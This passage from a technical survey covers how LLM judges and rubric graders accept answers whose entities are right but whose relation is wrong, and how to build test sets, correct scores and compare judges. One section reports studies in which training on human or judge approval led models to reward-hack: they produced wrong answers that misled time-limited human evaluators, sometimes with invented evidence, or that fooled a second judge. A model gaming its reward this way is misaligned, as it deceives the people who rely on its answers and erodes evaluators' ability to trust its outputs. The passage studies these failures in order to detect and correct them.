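The judge can also misapply the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "Vacuous Credit", where a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic advice when the required content is missing. An answer might, for example, earn credit on the criterion about the buyer by stressing the importance of identifying the buyer correctly.

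*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates such judging errors from gaps in the rubric itself. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives figures for both. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented that growth, but when strong judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to cover the listed points, while the rubric did too little to penalise wordiness, irrelevance and factual drift. A better judge won't fix a rubric that has criteria for the right names but none for how they are connected.

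*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric training first improved and then harmed answers to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The paper's remedy is to leave out some criteria at random so that the model can't rely on a fixed list. For near misses, the criterion about the relation should probably always stay in, because without it the swapped answer above would get full marks.

### Did RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

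In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The models either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, or wrote a program. They were based on Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which are now old and small.

For the passage questions, the team trained one model with a reward based on people's ratings of such arguments and another with a reward based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

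| Task and reward | Wrong answers passed before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of answers people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct, accuracy improved and the false-pass rate rose much less.

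Some of the misleading arguments resembled near misses: the trained model accurately quoted a sentence from the passage but falsely claimed that it supported an incorrect answer. Other arguments contained invented evidence or subtle errors about cause and effect. The study doesn't report how much each kind contributed to the increase.

The time limits probably made a large difference. Even before RLHF, evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of the passage answers, and guessing between two options would have misjudged about 50%. Wen and colleagues say results could differ with more or less capable evaluators, or with feedback more detailed than a right-or-wrong verdict.

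Later experiments with LLM judges found a similar pattern. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge earned rising rewards while its programs got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training with one judge produced answers that fooled a second judge used to check the results. These experiments didn't test whether the outputs would fool people too.

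### From false passes to careless relations

A lenient grader may teach a model to name the right entity without reliably getting the relation right, but this is an inference from two studies that did not measure wrong relations between right entities. Egashira and colleagues showed that models can learn to produce what a grader wrongly accepts, and Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

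Credit for near misses most plausibly changes a model's behavior when the model has learned the entity but is unsure of the relation. For example, a model might associate Florey with penicillin without having learned what he did. Strict grading would reward looking up his role or expressing uncertainty, but a grader that accepts "Florey discovered penicillin" removes the incentive to do either. There is less reason to expect a change where the model has already learned the relation, because a lenient grader rewards the true answer as much as the near miss.

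The habit would also have to spread to new questions. Egashira and colleagues tested their models on new sums of the same kind as those in training. A model might learn that one false claim about Florey earns full marks and still describe Chain's work correctly.

A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same questions. The first copy's grader would be strict, the second's would pass near misses, and the third's would pass the same number of wrong answers, chosen at random. People would then count wrong relations and wrong entities separately in each copy's answers to new questions. If the second copy stated more wrong relations than the other two but did not name more wrong entities, that would be good evidence that credit for near misses makes models less accurate about relations.

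## Testing a grader on near misses and correcting its scores

A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show how it handles near misses, because it averages them with every other kind of error. Measuring that requires writing answers in which only the relation is wrong. A test made of these answers can also show whether a change to the grader helps, but its results can't go directly into the standard formula for correcting a grader's scores.

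### Building the test set

Start with correct answers that state a whole claim, such as "Google bought YouTube", not a bare "Google". From each answer, write three more:

- A near miss keeps both entities and changes the relation or the roles, as in "Google sold YouTube" or "YouTube bought Google".
- A wrong-entity answer keeps the relation, as in "Microsoft bought YouTube".
- A paraphrase reverses the word order but keeps the meaning, as in "YouTube was bought by Google".

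The paraphrase matters because a grader might reject "YouTube bought Google" only because the names come in a different order from the reference answer. For role swaps, it is worth adding a false answer that keeps the order of the reference, which gives every combination of truth and word order:

| | Google first | YouTube first |
|---|---|---|
| True | Google bought YouTube | YouTube was bought by Google |
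| False | Google was bought by YouTube | YouTube bought Google |

A grader that works out the roles accepts the answers in the top row and rejects those in the bottom row. A grader that follows word order accepts the left column and rejects the right one, and a grader that only looks for the names accepts all four answers. If the test had only "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube bought Google", the grader that follows word order would get a perfect score.

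The false versions should be plausible, so "Chain supervised Florey" is a better test than "YouTube bought Google".

Errors written by hand may also be easier to spot than errors in ordinary prose. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) got more natural errors by changing the sources instead of the answers. A language model altered one fact in every passage that stated it, and other models answered questions from the altered passages. LLM judges then checked the answers against the original passages. The alterations included wrong entities and inverted relations. In one inversion, a jury in a trial over the drug Zantac found for the plaintiff instead of the defence, so a win also had to become a loss and a rise in share prices a fall. About half of the 897 answers repeated the false claim, and the judges caught about 85% of those across all types of alteration.

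People should confirm every label, ideally without knowing which version they are reading. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, 25 of the 300 altered records failed at least one of five automatic checks, such as whether the original fact still appeared in the passages. Mistakes like these can distort the results. If 8% of the answers labeled as near misses are actually correct, a grader that passes 30% of true near misses and 95% of correct answers will have a measured false-pass rate of about 35% rather than 30%.

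The labels on correct answers need the same care. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 answers that judges had flagged even though they avoided the planted error. The reviewers found no genuine false alarms. Each time, the judge had found another real error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear.

Automatic rewording can also change an answer's meaning. When Deng and colleagues altered students' science answers, replacing words with synonyms lowered the judge's accuracy more than typos or paraphrases did. But in the two rejected answers they examined, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the judge may have been right to reject them.

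Reviewers may also miss swaps, as the Moses experiments suggest. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects language models, included some deliberately poor paraphrases among those its annotators rated, which encouraged them to use the whole scale. A team could similarly include known swaps among the paraphrases to see how many its reviewers catch.

The number of near misses depends on the precision needed. If the true false-pass rate is about 30%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

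n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

near misses. Halving the margin takes four times as many. A team that wants the same precision for role swaps, different relations and overstated relations separately needs 323 of each, since 108 of each would give margins of almost 9 points. The near misses should come from different facts, because five versions of one fact aren't five independent tests.

The results should include the false-pass rate for each type of error and the false-rejection rate for paraphrases. Each near miss has a matching wrong-entity answer, so the two types can be compared pair by pair. Suppose that for 60 of 323 facts the grader passes only the near miss, and for 25 it passes only the wrong-entity answer. The false-pass rates differ by 10.8 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the grader seems to be more lenient towards near misses.

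### Why the relation has to change

A grader can do very well on a test that changes only entities and still accept near misses. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) had 20 language models list facts about Wikipedia subjects as triples. A judge, Gemma 4 26B, then decided whether retrieved passages supported each triple.

In a test, the judge passed 91.5% of 7,479 triples taken from Wikipedia. It also passed 2.2%, or about 67, of 3,065 false triples, each made by replacing a triple's object with one from another subject's triple with the same relation.

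In the YouTube example, this method might take an object from a triple about Facebook and produce (Google, bought, Instagram). This changes the entity but keeps the relation, so the 2.2% does not cover changed relations. It is also a fairly easy test, because passages about Google may not mention Instagram. For (Google, sold, YouTube) or (YouTube, bought, Google), the passages would contain both names, and the judge would have to check how they are connected. A judge that only checked whether the two names occurred together could do well on the first test and still accept every near miss as correct.

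Giordano and Razniewski conclude that their judge almost never accepts false facts. The control supports this for false objects, which include many of the errors they describe, such as wrong birth dates.

A control for relations would keep the subject and object and replace the relation between them. This takes more care than replacing objects, because a random relation may produce a triple that is nonsensical, as in (Google, birth date, YouTube), or true, as in (Google, owns, YouTube).

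### Correcting the share passed

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a system's accuracy if we know how often it makes them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses four quantities:

- θ is the system's true accuracy.
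- p is the share of all its answers that the judge passes.
- q1 is the share of correct answers that the judge passes.
- q0 is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches.

The share passed follows the same equation as in Jain and colleagues' regression:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

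A team estimates q0 and q1 from a sample of answers that people have labelled, then applies the formula to the share of all answers that the judge passed. The formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often. The formula is undefined when J is 0.

The raw share of answers a judge passes can be higher or lower than a system's true accuracy. In an example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Its raw share overstates the accuracy of any system below 75% and understates that of any system above it.

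The correction matters most when what is being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a judge to decide whether two review comments made the same criticism. The judge correctly identified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs. The formula would lower a raw match rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches would be mistakes, but it would leave a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

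The formula also works when accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) changed only the share of correct answers between the labelled sample and the test, the formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

### When the mix of errors changes

Because q0 is an average over all the wrong answers, this correction, like Jain and colleagues', overestimates accuracy if near misses become more common and the judge passes them more often than other errors.

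Suppose a system's accuracy stays at 60% and the judge passes 95% of its correct answers. The judge catches only 60% of near misses but 98% of other errors. These rates are illustrative. The 98% is close to what Gemma 4 achieved with replaced objects, but the 60% catch rate for near misses does not come from any study.

At first, 10% of the errors are near misses, so q0 = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = .942. Later, half the errors are near misses and q0 falls to .79, but the team keeps using .942.

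| Near misses as a share of errors | True accuracy | Share passed | Accuracy by the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 60% | 65.4% | 66.8% |

The system is no more accurate, but its corrected score has risen by 6.8 points. The correction even increases the error, since the raw share is only 5.4 points too high. The formula divides the 6.1-point rise in the share passed by .892, the old value of q0 + q1 − 1. If that value were .4, as it might be for a weak judge, the same rise would add 15 points to the corrected score. A team that trains a model against a lenient judge could cause this kind of shift and mistake it for progress.

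Taking q0 from the built test set doesn't solve the problem, because the set's mix of errors is artificial. If half of its wrong answers are near misses and half name the wrong entity, q0 is .79. Using that value in the first row of the table gives an accuracy of 51.8% instead of 60%.

The built test set can at least show how much the corrected accuracy depends on the share of errors that are near misses. In the second row, the corrected accuracy is 68% if none of the errors are near misses and 46% if all of them are. A team that doesn't know the share should report that range.

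Real comparisons have gone wrong in a similar way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (J = .38) than for Gemma (J = .09).

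Correcting a grader's scores can also make them less accurate when the error rates come from an older version of the system being graded. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents that had tried to fix 250 software problems, with automated tests showing which fixes worked. Three judges read the fixes without seeing the test results. For 20 pairs of older and newer agents, the judges' raw scores misestimated the difference in success rates by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer agent's score with the judge's error rates on the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points.

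Li also found that judges passed more of the failed fixes from more capable agents than from weaker ones on the same problems. This could be because better agents fail by narrower margins, but another result is evidence against that explanation. Li predicted that judges would pass more failed fixes for problems that many other agents had solved, since such fixes might be nearly right, but the judges passed fewer. Neither Fiedler nor Li labelled errors by type, so near misses may have had little to do with these grading failures.

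No correction helps if the judge catches nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects. The formula then gives an estimate of zero or less.

### Labelling the current answers

Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's rates separately for groups that it may treat differently, such as short and long answers. A team could also group answers by type of question, separating questions that ask for a name from those that ask what someone did, though this works only if the mix of errors within each group stays roughly the same. The team can't group answers by type of error, because it doesn't know an answer's error type before deciding that the answer is wrong.

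It is safer to have people label a random sample of the current system's answers. Prediction-powered inference then combines these labels with the judge's verdicts:

estimated accuracy = accuracy in the sample + λ × (share passed among all answers − share passed in the sample)

The weight λ is smaller for a less informative judge. In the second row of the table, the judge would pass about 65% of both the sample and the full set, so the estimate would stay near the 60% that people found. A new mix of errors doesn't bias the estimate, because the labeled sample has the same mix.

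The method still needs many human labels, and it isn't always accurate. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. In Li's study, adding the judges' verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, so the judges saved few labels.

Near misses also reduce what a judge can save under the older correction. With a very large number of judged answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the standard error becomes

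√[(1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

where m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people have labelled. With 100 of each and the rates in the first row of the table, the margin is about 3.5 points. If people labelled 200 random answers and the team ignored the judge, it would be 6.8 points. But if every error were a near miss, q0 would be .60 and the margin with the judge would be 8.4 points, so the team would do better without it.

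Whichever method a team uses, it should report the raw share passed, both judge rates with their margins, and where the labelled answers came from. Fiedler recommends giving the rates for each system being compared and making weaker claims when the rates differ between systems.

### Measuring what a repair costs

Signal detection, which Kamas and colleagues used to study readers, can show whether a change makes a judge better at recognising near misses or only stricter. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives the version for judges:

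d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(.5) is 0 and z(.975) is 1.96. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a judge catches 60% of near misses and rejects 5% of correct answers. After a change to its prompt, it catches 75% and rejects 12%. Its d′ has gone from 1.90 to 1.85, so the new prompt has made it stricter but no better at telling near misses from correct answers. If 60 of every 100 answers are correct and 4 are near misses, the change catches 0.6 more near misses and rejects 4.2 more correct answers. With 20 near misses instead of 4, it catches 3 more and still rejects 4.2 more correct answers.

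Making a grader stricter can also do harm that falls on one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer short questions or say "I don't know", with an LLM judge supplying the reward. At its normal setting, the judge passed many wrong answers, so they made it stricter. At the strictest setting, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions it had never trained on, Llama 3.1 8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known.

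Those twelve verdicts were enough to cause most of the loss. Yue and Vance copied another judge's strict verdicts and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 31% of the capitals when all twelve answers passed and 97% when all twelve failed. Its overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal the problem. A strict check on relations might likewise reject correct answers that state an unusual relation, such as "co-led", so a team should count false rejections separately for each kind of relation.

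### Restating the claim

One fix is to have the judge write down who did what, such as who bought which company, before it sees the reference answer.

The evidence for this is indirect. Giordano and Razniewski gave their judge claims already written as triples, which resemble restated claims. It rejected 8.5% of the true Wikipedia triples, partly because the search didn't always retrieve the right passage. They didn't compare triples with ordinary sentences or change any relations, so the 8.5% doesn't measure how many true claims are rejected because of restating.

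Restating could also hide an error. A model biased toward Google as the buyer may "restate" the swapped answer as the true one, much as Deng's judge read a correct explanation into the single word "solution". A team can test this step, which triple checking also depends on, by running it alone on the built test set and counting how many swaps remain in the restated answers. Running it on the paraphrases will show whether it creates new swaps.

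### Asking about the relation separately

Better evidence supports asking a specific question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. A good explanation should let the person fix the problem, but some gave advice that wouldn't work. Three judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true and on whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed.

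The table shows how well the two ratings separated explanations with working advice from the rest. The score is the chance that an explanation with working advice gets a higher rating than one without it, with ties counting half, so guessing gives .50.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would the change work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | .62 | .97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .57 | .92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | .56 | .67 |

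The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for having true reasons, so that question filtered out few of them. The specific question worked very well for two judges and poorly for the third. Near misses pose a similar problem, since most of an answer may be true while the part that matters is false. However, the study did not test changed relations.

The order of the questions may also matter. Luna's rating of overall quality separated good advice from bad with a score of .94 when Luna gave it after answering the specific question, and .89 when Luna gave it in a separate call. A judge could therefore grade the relation before giving an overall mark.

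The relation mark should probably be yes or no. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the judge's accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. These results don't show how many correct answers the grader would wrongly reject, which depends on where the team sets the pass mark and whether an answer must get the relation right to pass.

### Using a stronger judge

A stronger judge may be better at telling answers apart, stricter, or both. The three judges in Li's study show the difference between discrimination and strictness. The first two columns are medians across the 35 coding agents, and d′ is a rough calculation from those medians.

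| Judge | Failed fixes passed | Working fixes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 0.90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 1.02 |

GPT-6 Sol passed far fewer failed fixes than Gemini, but it also rejected more than twice as many working ones. Its d′ was only slightly higher, so most of the difference came from strictness.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested how well judges of different sizes and generations chose the better of two answers. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% for the next size up and 67.8% for the largest. On another set, PandaLM, the largest was no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Successive versions of a second model family, MiniMax, showed no reliable improvement on any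 of the sets. A team should rerun the near-miss test whenever it replaces the judge, even if the replacement is newer or larger.

### Adding more judges

Majority voting corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge for several votes on each LLMBar pair and measured how strongly its errors were correlated, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was .944 to .972 for Qwen3 judges and .664 to .706 for MiniMax judges.

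A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five votes with a correlation of .95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of .70 are equivalent to 1.3.

For the smallest Qwen3 model, one, three and five votes gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. This isn't a fair test of voting, because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with more independent votes. The predictions for all the repeated-vote juries are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Allowing for the correlation between errors reduced this to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

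Mixing different models helps, but less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was .391, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

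This task is similar to checking a relation. When all nine judges were wrong, about half the time they saw a contradiction where most people saw none. Adding more judges like these may therefore do little to keep correct paraphrases from being marked wrong.

Using a different kind of model may not make the errors independent either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The same prompts tended to mislead both. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, one typed decision model made 84 high-confidence errors on rating scales, and the middle rating from three LLM judges repeated 82 of them.

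Yue and Vance also tried a majority vote of five judges. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former capitals, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused questions about 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The veto that Jain and colleagues tried catches more errors than a majority vote, but it lets a minority of judges reject a correct answer.

Repeated votes can still show which answers need a second look. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and sent the answer to people if the runs disagreed too much. Requiring more agreement raised the judge's accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but reduced the share of answers it graded from 98.2% to 85.6%. By these figures, the judge would have been right on only about half of the extra answers sent to people, so this was a good way to choose them. But nearly three quarters of the judge's original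 mistakes remained in the answers it still graded.

Even a unanimous panel makes such mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be wrong together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten unanimous judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A team that sends only split votes to human reviewers will miss the errors that all its judges make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers that every judge passed.
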